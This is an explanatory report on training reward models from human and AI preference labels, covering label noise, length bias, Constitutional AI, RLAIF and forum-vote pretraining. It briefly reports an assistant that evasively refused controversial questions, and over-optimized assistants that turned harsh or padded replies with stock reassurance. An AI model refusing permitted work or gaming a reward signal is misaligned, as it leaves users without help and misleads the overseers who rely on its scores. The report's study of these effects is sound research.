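# Training reward models on many AI labels and a few human ones

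## Reward models, human labels and AI labels

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores answers, usually ones that a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) has written in response to a prompt. Developers train it to give higher scores to the answers people would prefer. They then use its scores in place of human judgments, because training a language model takes far more judgments than a team of annotators could supply. Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and developers adjust the language model until its answers score well.

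The comparisons can come from people, who are slow and must be paid, or from a second language model, which is almost free but has its own biases. A developer can therefore buy a small set of human judgments, generate a much larger set of AI judgments, and train on both. Many do, but outsiders know little about the proportions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook that has been revised since, describes the exact balance in the latest models as unknown.

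### What the scores are for

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the language model moves further from its starting point, so that it does not learn to produce unnatural text that scores highly.

Best-of-N sampling is simpler and doesn't change the language model. The language model writes N answers to the same prompt, say 16, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Developers also rank answers this way to choose training examples. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists this use alongside the other two.

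All of these procedures favor answers with high scores, including those the reward model overrates. If it slightly overrates long answers, the highest-scoring of 16 answers will tend to be long. This is part of why Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, prefer to think of a reward model as a target for optimization rather than an accurate picture of human values.

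### From a preference pair to a loss

The training data consists of preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two answers and a label marking one of them as better. Developers ask for comparisons because people and AI models find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Some early projects asked annotators to rate their preference on an eight-point scale, which the developers then reduced to a choice of one answer over the other. The preferred answer may still be wrong. If both answers to a mathematics question are wrong, the label shows only which is less bad.

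To turn such choices into scores, developers use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each answer a positive strength s, and let the chance that A beats B be A's part of the total:

P(A preferred to B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so let the strength be the exponential of a score, s = e^r. Dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) gives

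P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible. That means maximizing the product of these probabilities over all pairs, or equivalently minimizing the average of their negative logarithms. For a single pair the quantity to minimize is the Bradley-Terry loss:

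loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other))

If the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.2 and the other one 0.4, the difference is 0.8, σ(0.8) is about 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the label were reversed, the loss would be −log 0.31, or about 1.17. A training step widens or narrows the gap to fit the label, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, so a pair that the model already gets right with confidence has almost no effect.

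The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. The two answers in a pair always share a prompt, so the loss never compares scores across prompts. A score of 1.2 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

### Where the labels come from

Human labels are judgments made by people, and large developers mostly buy them from data vendors. Lambert describes the process as slow and uncertain. Buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions, then the vendor delivers the labels in weekly batches. In his example of a small contract, worth about $500,000, delivery takes six weeks. Buyers expect to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones. Preference pairs work best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a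 set bought for last year's model is less useful for this year's.

An AI label is a label that a language model or other AI model makes. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical recipe. The prompt contains instructions, the original text and the two candidate answers, and ends by asking the model which answer it prefers. The researchers take the probabilities that the model assigns to the replies "1" and "2", rather than the reply itself, and rescale them to sum to one, which might give 0.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second. Language models tend to favor an answer because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers ask again with the order reversed and average the results.

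The outcome is a soft label, and the Bradley-Terry loss extends to it easily. If q is the labeler's probability that A is better and P is the reward model's, the loss is −q log P − (1 − q) log(1 − P), which is smallest when P equals q. If q is 0.6, the reward model should learn to score A about 0.41 higher than the other response. Training on soft labels therefore teaches the reward model to reproduce the labeler's preferences, including its uncertainty.

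A heuristic label comes from a rule or from existing signals such as forum votes. In mathematics, a program can mark the answer with the correct result as better. Lambert's example of an instruction that a program can check is to write a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer prompts a model with and without the letter condition, pairs the two poems under the stricter prompt, and marks the one written with the condition as preferred. The label is cheap, but it doesn't show which poem is better as a poem.

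Human labels are scarce mainly because they are expensive and slow to collect. Lee and colleagues estimated that a human label cost $0.67 and an AI label $0.06 at 2023 prices. In the 2026 text of his book, Lambert puts a human label at $1 to more than $10 and an AI label at under a cent, so the ratio has grown from about eleven to at least a hundred. Human prices depend heavily on the task, and simple comparisons can still be cheap. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models from very large preference sets, cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. But there were fewer than 20 of them, and together they finished 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, so a million pairs would take them about seven years.

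### Random error and systematic error

Whether cheap labels can replace scarce ones depends less on how often they are wrong than on how they are wrong.

Take random error first. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability P, and some fault reverses each label with probability e, regardless of the pair. The recorded label favors A if the person chose A and no flip occurred, which has probability (1 − e)P, or if the person chose B and a flip did occur, which has probability e(1 − P). Together these make

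(1 − 2e)P + e

The expression minus one half equals (1 − 2e)(P − ½), so as long as e is below one half, the answer that was ahead stays ahead. In the example above, a flip rate of 0.2 lowers the probability that A is preferred from 0.69 to 0.61 and the score difference from 0.8 to about 0.46, but A still scores higher than B.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, call a reward rank-preserving if it orders every pair of answers as the true reward does. They prove that reinforcement learning against such a reward, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, produces a policy (here, a language model) that scores higher on the true reward than the starting one. The guarantee assumes unlimited data. In practice, more labels can make up for random errors, but the number needed to tell a preference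 from a coin toss grows with the inverse square of the preference probability's distance from one half. Randomly flipping 20% of labels therefore roughly triples the number needed, and flipping 40% multiplies it by about 25. In one of their toy tasks with 10,000 training pairs, flipping 40% of the labels reduced the accuracy of a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss from 89.8% to 58.3%.

Systematic error depends on features of the answers, and more labels do not average it out. Suppose a short answer A has a true score of 1.2, a long answer B has a true score of 0.4, and an AI judge behaves as though B's length were worth an extra 1.3. The judge chooses A with probability σ(0.8 − 1.3), or about 0.38. A million of its labels would give a very precise estimate of this probability, and a reward model trained on them would rank B above A.

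Worse, the bias won't be visible during training. A true score plus a bonus for length is itself a score, so the biased labels fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly as well as unbiased ones would. The loss goes down as usual, and the reward model does well on held-out pairs labeled by the same judge.

Nishimori and colleagues also describe an annotator who always prefers answers from GPT-4 to those from GPT-3, its weaker predecessor, regardless of quality. This annotator is wrong whenever GPT-3 wrote the better answer, so their guarantee, which requires error rates below one half, does not apply.

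Real judges do have such habits, and the habits differ between models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measures the preference for longer answers on pairs in which one answer expands on the other. It was +0.44 for Meta's Llama 3.3-70B and +0.40 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but close to zero for OpenAI's GPT-4o and −0.12 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which leaned towards the shorter text. A developer therefore has to work out the length correction for each judge by comparing that judge with people. Other features to check include list formatting, jargon, excessive agreement with the user and vagueness, which *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) covers.

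*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that length confounds human judgments too, and that the bias of AI judges differs from that of human annotators. It cites an estimate in which an AI labeler told to prefer longer answers reproduced 57.1% of the human labels from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. Some of those longer answers were presumably better, so the figure is only an upper limit on the damage from length bias. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data "low-noise and high-bias". That seems right as a tendency, though human data still has some bias and AI data some noise.

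The most common check on AI labels is the agreement rate, which is how often they match human labels on the same pairs. It does not distinguish random errors from systematic ones. If people prefer the longer answer in 80% of pairs, a judge that always picks the longer answer agrees with them 80% of the time. So does a judge that reads carefully but flips a random fifth of its labels. With enough data, a reward model trained on the careful judge's labels learns to rank answers correctly, while one trained on the other judge's labels learns only to prefer longer answers.

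### Four ways to combine them

The simplest way to combine human and AI labels is to pool them and train on both with equal weight. Anthropic's Constitutional AI used a version of this, with human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. Developers can instead train in sequence, first on the many cheap AI-labeled pairs and then on the small human-labeled set, so that the human labels make the final adjustments. They can also give labels from trusted sources more weight than labels from doubtful ones, and some methods of this kind estimate how many human labels an AI label is worth. Or they can ask people to label only chosen pairs, ideally the ones where the AI label is probably wrong, and use the AI labels for the rest.

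Suppose a developer has 100,000 labels, 5,000 from people and the rest from the judge that favors long answers. On pairs like the one above, people choose the short answer with probability 0.69 and the judge with probability 0.38. Pooling the labels gives the short answer an average probability of about 0.39, so the reward model still learns the wrong order. To correct the order, the human share of labels on such pairs would have to rise from 5% to about 39%, or each human label would need about twelve times the weight of an AI label.

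If pairs of this kind make up a tenth of the set and the developer can find them, the same 5,000 human labels would cover half of them, and the order would be correct with equal weights. These pairs are hard to find because the AI labels alone don't show which labels are wrong.

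## Human labels for helpfulness, AI labels for harmlessness

In December 2022, Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which describes a way to train an assistant to be harmless without any human labels about harm. People compared answers for helpfulness, a language model compared answers for harmlessness, and one reward model learned from both sets of comparisons.

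Anthropic split the labels this way because its previous assistant, trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, was too evasive. Crowdworkers had tended to reward evasive replies to harmful requests, so the assistant often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable message. The researchers wanted an assistant that would decline a harmful request and explain why. Getting this from human labels would have required new instructions and another round of collection, but with AI labels they could rewrite a sentence of the AI's instructions. They also hoped to spare people the unpleasant work of tricking a model into harmful output.

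### From a written principle to a soft label

The researchers began with an assistant trained only on human helpfulness labels, which would answer harmful requests quite willingly. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, of which people had written 42,496 and a language model the rest. The assistant criticized each of its answers in the light of a written principle and then rewrote it, four times over. The researchers trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers, together with ordinary helpful ones. The labeling then went as follows:

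1. The newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt.
2. The researchers draw one of 16 written principles at random. One of them asks for the less harmful answer, the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.
3. A separate language model, the feedback model, receives the conversation, the principle and the two answers, set out as options A and B of a multiple-choice question. A few worked examples come first.
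4. The researchers turn the feedback model's probabilities for A and B into a soft label, as in the recipe described earlier.

Soft labels gave much better results than labels of 0 and 1, probably because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated (answers it rated 70% likely were right about 70% of the time). Drawing from 16 principles also made the reward model more robust than using a single principle.

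In a second version, the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose. This made it more accurate on test questions but made its probabilities unreliable, because a model that has just argued for option A gives A nearly 100%. The researchers therefore limited every label to between 40% and 60%. A label of 99% trains the reward model toward a score gap of about 4.6 between the two responses, compared with 0.41 for a label of 60%. The limit preserves which response the AI preferred but removes nearly all of its stated confidence. Without the limit, the trained assistant gave more extreme responses.

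The reward model's training set contained 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, all labeled by humans, and 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, all labeled by AI. Humans labeled 42.5% of the total. Bai and colleagues remark that they could have mixed human and AI labels within each category, but they wanted to show that the technique worked without human harm labels.

People still shaped the harmlessness labels. Researchers wrote the principles and worked examples, and the feedback model that reasoned in writing had learned from human helpfulness labels.

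### What crowdworkers thought of the result

Crowdworkers tested the trained assistants by conversing with two models at once and choosing the better answer to each message. The researchers converted 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness into Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess. At a given level of helpfulness, the Constitutional AI models were less harmful than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They were also almost never evasive.

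This comparison is weaker evidence for AI labels than it looks. The crowdworkers in the final test were told to prefer the answer that engaged with the request when answers were equally harmless. The workers who had earlier labeled harmlessness pairs for the human-labeled models had no such instruction, and Bai and colleagues suspect that those labels rewarded evasion. The human-labeled models were therefore trained on a different standard from the one used to test them. They also started reinforcement learning from a plain pretrained model, while the Constitutional AI models started from the one trained on rewritten answers. The result shows that Constitutional AI as a whole beat Anthropic's older method, but not how much of the gain came from the source of the labels.

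Too much reinforcement learning also made the assistant overly harsh, or led it to add stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its replies to harmful prompts. The researchers attributed this to over-optimizing against the reward model. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help, though they judged this by reading outputs and did not measure it.

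"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" measured the accuracy of AI judgments on 438 comparisons outside the training set, which the researchers had written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. When the largest models reasoned in writing, they were nearly as accurate as a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. This is good evidence that a language model can recognize harm in examples that researchers consider clear enough to write down, but only indirect evidence that the AI labels on the 182,831 training pairs are accurate.

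### The same pairs, labeled twice

Lee and colleagues objected that Constitutional AI had left open whether AI labels could replace human ones. To compare the two on the same data, they had Google's PaLM 2 Large relabel pairs of responses that already had human labels. They used 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and two sets of more than 40,000 pairs each from Anthropic's public data, one for helpful dialogue and one for harmless dialogue.

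For each task, the researchers trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and then trained a small language model with each reward model. Human raters judged the results on about 2,000 test items, with three raters per item. They ranked the answers for summaries and helpful dialogue, and marked each answer as harmful or harmless for harmless dialogue. The baseline is the same language model before reinforcement learning.

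| | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate, AI labels with human labels (best prompt) | 78.0% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Accuracy on held-out human labels, reward model trained on human labels | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| Accuracy on held-out human labels, reward model trained on AI labels | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |
| Final model trained on human labels | preferred to baseline 73% of the time | preferred to baseline 64% of the time | 76% of answers harmless |
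| Final model trained on AI labels | preferred to baseline 71% of the time | preferred to baseline 63% of the time | 88% of answers harmless |
| AI-label model preferred to human-label model | 50% | 52% | not compared this way |

For summaries and helpful dialogue, raters had no clear preference between the two final models. Both wrote longer answers than the baseline, which raters may have liked for their length alone. After a statistical correction for length, the AI-label model won 47% of the direct comparisons on summaries and 50% on helpful dialogue, so the two models remained about equal. The correction reduced both models' lead over the baseline on summaries by 12 points.

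Lee and colleagues measured the 78% agreement rate on summaries only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident, which are presumably the easier ones. They conclude that the AI labeler does well by comparing this rate with an earlier estimate that human annotators agree with each other on 73% to 77% of such pairs, but the comparison may favor the AI. Agreement also depends a good deal on the size of the labeler. On the same task, the smallest PaLM 2 agreed with people only 62.7% of the time.

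On all three tasks, the reward model trained on AI labels was 2 to 8 points less accurate at predicting human preferences than the one trained on human labels, yet the language model trained against it did as well or better. One reason may be that held-out human labels reflect the habits of the people who made them, and a reward model trained on those people's other labels can score higher by copying those habits. A reward model's accuracy on human labels was a poor guide to the final model's quality here, which is a problem for using agreement with people to test a mixed-label reward model.

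The gain on harmless dialogue, 88% against 76%, fits Anthropic's finding. I would not count the two results as independent, though, because both relied on human harmlessness labels from the same Anthropic collection effort. They may show that this set of human labels was weak.

Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model on human and AI labels together, for summarization only. The resulting language model beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. They suggest that a much larger set of AI labels might help, or that training on AI labels before human ones might. They tested only one ratio of human to AI labels.

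### What a split by subject leaves unmeasured

Splitting the labels by subject can show that one reward model can learn from both sources and that people like the resulting assistant. It can't show how quality depends on the human share, because that share is either 0% or 100% within each subject. If Anthropic had discarded half of its human helpfulness pairs, the human share of all pairs would have fallen from 42.5% to 27%, but every harmlessness label would still have come from the AI. Any loss of quality would therefore have measured the value of helpfulness data.

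This split also provides no check on the AI's errors. No pair in the training set has both a human and an AI label, so their agreement rate can't be computed. If the feedback model favored reassuring phrases too much, there would be no human harmlessness labels to offset that bias. The human helpfulness labels might reduce it, since the same network learns from both sets, but they concern different prompts. Lee and colleagues found that a different AI labeler disagreed with people on more than a quarter of harmlessness pairs, which suggests how large the gap could be but doesn't show who was right.

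The developers could have checked the AI labels by having people label a random 1,000 of the harmlessness pairs. At Lee and colleagues' estimate of $0.67 per human label, this would have cost only $670. It would have measured the agreement rate between human and AI labels to within about three percentage points, and let the developers look for patterns in the disagreements, which matter more than the rate.

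Answers to harmful prompts are compared only for harm, and answers to ordinary prompts only for helpfulness. A question about safe doses of a medicine involves both, but it may have no label that weighs one against the other. The reward model will still score each answer, and how it weighs helpfulness against harm will depend on how it generalizes from the two sets of comparisons.

### What developers report now

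Since Constitutional AI and the Google comparison, developers have moved to more varied ways of combining human and AI labels. Few of them publish enough detail to calculate what share of the labels came from humans.

Some preference data is still labeled entirely by people, and some is labeled entirely by AI. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) presents an open set of human-labeled preference pairs covering many tasks and languages, which its developers at the chipmaker Nvidia used to train reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a paper on testing reward models, describes the preference data behind Tulu, a family of open language models, as 270,000 pairs, all judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

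*Command A* (2025), a report from the company Cohere, describes a reward model trained on a mixture of human and AI labels in two stages. The first stage used about 4 million lower-quality pairs, which an ensemble of existing reward models had relabeled. The second used about 350,000 high-quality pairs at a much lower learning rate. These made up about 8% of all pairs, and the human share was smaller still because model ensembles supplied some of the second-stage labels. When an ensemble's label contradicted a human annotation, Cohere moved the pair to the first stage. This check requires pairs with both kinds of label, so Constitutional AI could not have used it on its harmlessness labels. Training on the lower-quality labels first resembles preference model pretraining.

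In other cases it is hard to say which labels count as human. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a ByteDance model that handles images and text, combines human rankings with pairs generated by rule. ByteDance's latest reward models ranked the answers first, to guide the human annotators. This saves time, but it probably also pulls the human labels towards the reward models' rankings. If so, later agreement between the two would overstate how good the reward models are.

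*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model after pretraining, uses no new human annotation. Its developers took prompts from the human comparison data that Anthropic released in 2022 but did not train on the human labels. Instead, they scored the answers with an open reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project and added a penalty for length. People contributed labels to Skywork-Reward-V2, so the recipe still relies indirectly on human judgment, but developers who use the recipe have no direct control over whose judgment it was.

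xAI, in its November 2025 announcement of Grok 4.1, reported using advanced reasoning models as reward models for qualities that no program can verify. Lee and colleagues had tried something similar in 2023, when they had a language model rate each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to those from a reward model trained on the same small labeler's preferences 60% of the time. With this method there may be no preference pairs to label, and so no human share to report. The human judgments in xAI's announcement come at the end, in blind comparisons on live traffic, where users preferred the new model to its predecessor 64.78% of the time.

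Anthropic has become less specific since 2022, when it published exact label counts. The system card released with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) lists reinforcement learning from both human and AI feedback, and mentions crowd workers who select preferred answers. The shorter summaries that Anthropic (2026) provides for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 describe only "substantial post-training" towards the values in Claude's constitution, and mention neither human nor AI preference labels.

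## Pretraining on forum votes, then fine-tuning on human labels

Cohere's two-stage recipe resembles one that Anthropic researchers described in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). They found preferences that people had already shown, without being paid, in forum votes and Wikipedia's edit history.

Their method, preference model pretraining, adds one stage to the usual training. After a language model learns to predict text, it trains as a reward model on millions of pairs with heuristic labels, and then on the few thousand or tens of thousands of pairs that the developer cares about.

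### Votes, accepted answers and vandalism

Most of the pretraining pairs, 5.8 million, came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Askell and colleagues gave each answer a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, with an extra point if the person who asked had accepted the answer. Answers with 3 and 7 upvotes therefore get different scores, but answers with 100 and 110 get the same score if neither or both were accepted. They then drew two answers to the same question with different scores and marked the higher-scoring one as better. Another 1.1 million pairs came from Reddit comments, and 1.4 million came from Wikipedia edits that reversed suspected vandalism, with the restored text marked as better.

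The researchers fine-tuned models with and without pretraining on forum votes, using seven datasets. One held people's choices between summaries, one asked for the sensible ending to a passage, and five held ethical judgments. Only the summary dataset tests what a reward model for an assistant has to do, which is predict which output people prefer. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the extra stage clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters and had no visible effect on smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. For the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, most of the benefit came with fewer than about 10,000 pairs. Forum votes can therefore replace some purpose-made labels, but the benefit shrinks as the purpose-made set grows.

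When the researchers pretrained the reward model only on pairs of answers ranked by votes, it did better than a model that skipped this stage if both had very few fine-tuning examples, but worse once they had more. They fixed this by also training the model to predict the text of the better answer. They guess that a model trained only on comparisons learns to rely on trivial features such as length.

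*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) then used the same procedure for a working assistant. Crowdworkers made about 162,000 comparisons over the project, well above the range in which the earlier experiments showed the largest gains. If the pretraining mixture was the same size as in 2021, with 8.3 million forum and Wikipedia pairs, the human comparisons would be about 2% of all pairs.

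### Why "good or bad" beat "better or worse"

Askell and colleagues tried two ways of using a forum pair in the first stage. One trains the model to score answer A above answer B. The other, which they call binary, puts the word GOOD or BAD in front of each answer and trains the model to score "GOOD: A" above "BAD: A", and "BAD: B" above "GOOD: B". Each binary comparison involves a single answer with two different tags, so the model learns whether an answer is good but not how much better A is than B.

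The binary form transferred better to the fine-tuning sets, by about 5 points of accuracy at 500 pairs and 2 points at 5,000. The researchers' explanation is that a model trained on rankings learns a detailed ordering of texts, which fine-tuning has to undo first if the new task orders texts differently.

They tested this on made-up data. They assigned a random ranking to 676 two-letter symbols, pretrained models on versions of the ranking with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, and fine-tuned each model on the original. The more swaps there were, the less pretraining helped, and with enough swaps it hurt. A model pretrained only to tell the top half from the bottom half did about as well as one pretrained on a moderately scrambled ranking. Binary pretraining therefore gives up some benefit when the pretraining preferences match the fine-tuning ones, but limits the damage when they don't.

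### Fifteen million pairs from Stack Exchange

The 2021 experiments used small fine-tuning sets and didn't examine the effect of enlarging the first stage. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, studied this with about 15 million pairs and models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

From each forum post with enough replies, they sampled two with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes, counting the asker's acceptance as one more upvote) and marked the higher one as preferred. Most posts have only one reply and yield no pair. In one physics pair, a plain paragraph with 4 upvotes is preferred to a rambling reply several times as long with none. Reward models trained on pairs that differed by one or two votes predicted human choices about as well as those trained on pairs that differed by eleven or more (63.1% against 62.5%), but they scored about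 five points lower on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

The team chose among forums by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. They measured accuracy on human choices using votes from Chatbot Arena.

| Source of pairs | Human choices | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 84.4% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics board only | 62.9% | 83.3% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 77.0% |
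| Quora | 60.2% | 69.0% |

Stack Exchange also came first of the three forums on the other tests. Surprisingly, a model trained only on votes on mathematics answers predicted general preferences as well as one trained on every subject. Wang and colleagues conclude that preferences carry over between subjects. It may also be that voters on mathematics boards and other boards reward the same broad qualities, such as a complete reply that addresses the question.

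They also tried cleaning the votes with an existing reward model, dropping every pair in which it scored the losing answer higher. This raised the Quora model's RewardBench accuracy from 69.0% to 85.4% but barely changed the Stack Exchange model's. When they trained on Stack Exchange pairs that the filter would have dropped, RewardBench accuracy fell to between 16% and 20%, far below chance. They take this as a sign that the dropped votes were real preferences pointing the other way, and they left the data unfiltered. The experiment can't show that, because pairs selected for contradicting a reward model will teach the opposite of that model's preferences whether or not the voters judged well.

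The researchers followed Askell's group in using forum pairs, and say they also used its binary approach. But the loss they give is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on two answers, which Askell's group called the ranked form and found to transfer less well. Their results don't show how the tagged version would have performed at this scale.

### Where more votes helped

After training, the team measured the Bradley-Terry loss on three kinds of test. The results split sharply.

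Adversarial tests contain answers that look good but aren't, for example because someone inserted a factual error or because the answer is fluent but off topic. On these tests, the loss fell steadily with more training data for models of every size.

The objective tests, which have checkable answers, covered mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and following instructions. The smallest model didn't improve on any of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved a little on two and got worse on some harder ones, and the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them.

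Subjective tests record which answer a person or an AI judge liked better. On these tests, the loss levelled off early or even rose for every model size, whether the preferences came from crowd votes on Chatbot Arena, trained annotators in the HelpSteer2 dataset, or GPT-4 labels.

This is an awkward result for a method meant to learn human preferences. Wang and colleagues attribute it mainly to style. Early in training, their models relied heavily on length. They were right on 82% of the held-out forum pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. With more data, the first figure stayed the same and the second rose. Their explanation is that the reward model learns to rely less on style while many voters and AI judges are still influenced by it, so the model's predictions diverge from their choices and the loss rises.

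The evidence supports part of this. The team corrected for four style features (length, lists, headers and bold text) by fitting their weights on each test set. After the correction, the 72-billion model did better than the 7-billion one on the two human-labeled tests, an advantage that was not visible in the raw scores. The team also used the models for best-of-N sampling, picking from 256 answers per prompt. When an AI judge was instructed to value conciseness, the picks' ratings kept improving up to about 10 million training pairs. When a judge was asked only for the best output, the ratings of the 72-billion model's picks peaked at 0.6 million.

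But style doesn't explain why more votes failed to help. Even after the correction, the loss didn't fall with more training data, which the researchers call an open question. Their style explanation is especially weak for HelpSteer2, where the loss was also flat but the correction hardly changed the results, so style can't have been masking much.

Noise in the tests may account for some of the rest. In one Arena example, the voter preferred a false proof that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. The reward model gave a higher score to the other answer, which had a correct counterexample (2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13). A test full of such votes will penalize a good reward model. It seems just as likely, though, that Stack Exchange voters don't share the tastes of people chatting with an assistant, in which case another 15 million votes wouldn't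 help. The team similarly expects progress on subjective preferences to come more from better annotation than from larger pretraining sets.

### Fine-tuning on 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs

The team then fine-tuned reward models on three preference datasets, starting either from WorldPM or from the ordinary language model. It reports relative gains, so an increase from 60.75% to 69.30% appears as 14%. The table below gives plain accuracy for the 72-billion-parameter model, after the style correction. The objective column averages five tests, and the adversarial column averages three.

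| Fine-tuning set | Human choices, without → with WorldPM | Objective tests | Adversarial tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 64.8% → 66.7% | 65.5% → 70.8% | 83.0% → 86.4% |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 pairs | 65.1% → 66.9% | 68.0% → 71.6% | 84.0% → 83.5% |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | 68.1% → 68.9% | 73.5% → 74.8% | 85.9% → 85.5% |

On the objective tests, the gain shrinks from 5.3 points to 3.6 and then 1.3 as the fine-tuning set grows, which agrees with the 2021 finding. On human choices, the gain is about 2 points for both smaller sets and under 1 point for the largest. The most useful result for a developer is that a reward model with WorldPM pretraining and 7,000 pairs beat one without it and with 100,000 pairs in every column, though it lost to one without it and with 800,000 pairs on human choices and objective tests.

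Style-corrected scores understate how much pretraining helps when the fine-tuning set is small, because a reward model in use gets no style correction. On a set of deliberately misleading answers, pretraining raised the HelpSteer2 model's score from 84.9% to 87.3% with the correction and from 69.4% to 80.3% without it. A model fine-tuned on 7,000 pairs alone relies heavily on style, and pretraining on forum votes reduces that reliance.

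The paper calls all three datasets human, which is wrong for at least one of them. *LRHP* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2024), a paper on finding preference data that suits a given purpose, lists UltraFeedback as AI-labeled. The result on its 100,000 pairs therefore shows that pretraining on votes helps before fine-tuning on AI labels, not human ones. HelpSteer2 comes from trained human annotators. For the RLHFlow set, the Qwen team gives a size but no breakdown of who or what made the labels, so its human share is unclear. Because dataset size and label source change together across the table, some of the shrinking gain could come from the change of source.

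That leaves the 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs as the one clear case of human labels used after forum votes. They make up about 0.05% of all the training pairs. The other 99.95% also come from people, as votes, though the votes were not cast on the question the developer is asking. The comparison of human shares across studies later in this report has to allow for this.

The team also tested WorldPM in reinforcement learning. It trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on in-house preference data, one starting from WorldPM, and used each to train a 32-billion-parameter language model. On the team's own tests, the language model trained with the WorldPM-based reward model scored 7.9 points higher in programming, 5.0 in following instructions and 4.6 in creative writing, but only 1.1 in open question answering. AI judges score tests of this type, so these results don't show whether people would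 prefer its answers.

### What the second stage overwrites

When a reward model is trained on cheap labels first and human labels second, the cheap labels stop updating it once the second stage starts, whereas in a pooled set they would keep updating it throughout training. How much of their effect remains depends on how far the human labels move the model.

In the earlier example, the short answer A has a true lead of 0.8 and answer B has a length bonus of 1.3. If the first stage teaches the reward model both numbers exactly and the second stage adjusts only the bonus, the model starts the second stage giving A a 38% chance, while people choose A 69% of the time. Each human-labeled pair like this one lowers the bonus, on average, by the learning rate (the size of a training step) times the gap between those percentages. At a learning rate of 0.001, that is about 0.0003 per pair at first.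 After 500 pairs the bonus is still about 1.15, so the model still ranks B first. After roughly 2,000 pairs the bonus falls below 0.8 and the model ranks A first. If the two answers in every human pair are equally long, no number of pairs will change the bonus.

So a small human set corrects the biases that its pairs expose and leaves the others. A theorem discussed later, alongside methods for weighting labels, gives conditions under which fine-tuning can't remove such a bias.

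A higher learning rate would remove the length bonus faster, but it would also erase more of what the model correctly learned in the forum stage. Askell and colleagues used a tenth of the language-model pretraining rate in the forum stage and a hundredth in the fine-tuning stage. In the example, cutting the rate by a factor of ten means that the developer needs 20,000 pairs of the revealing type, or ten passes over the same 2,000. *LRHP* didn't lower the rate for fine-tuning, arguing that its human set was tiny and would update the model only a few times.

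Fine-tuning erased a useful skill that WorldPM had learned from forum votes. Before fine-tuning, WorldPM was right about 90% of the time on a test that hides factual errors in chat answers. Afterward, the 72-billion-parameter versions scored between 79% and 85%, about the same as models not trained on the forum data. Qwen's researchers stopped each fine-tuning run where the loss on held-out pairs from the fine-tuning set was lowest, but this loss doesn't measure what the model forgets. A developer could keep a few tests on which the first-stage model does well and stop when its scores on them begin to fall.

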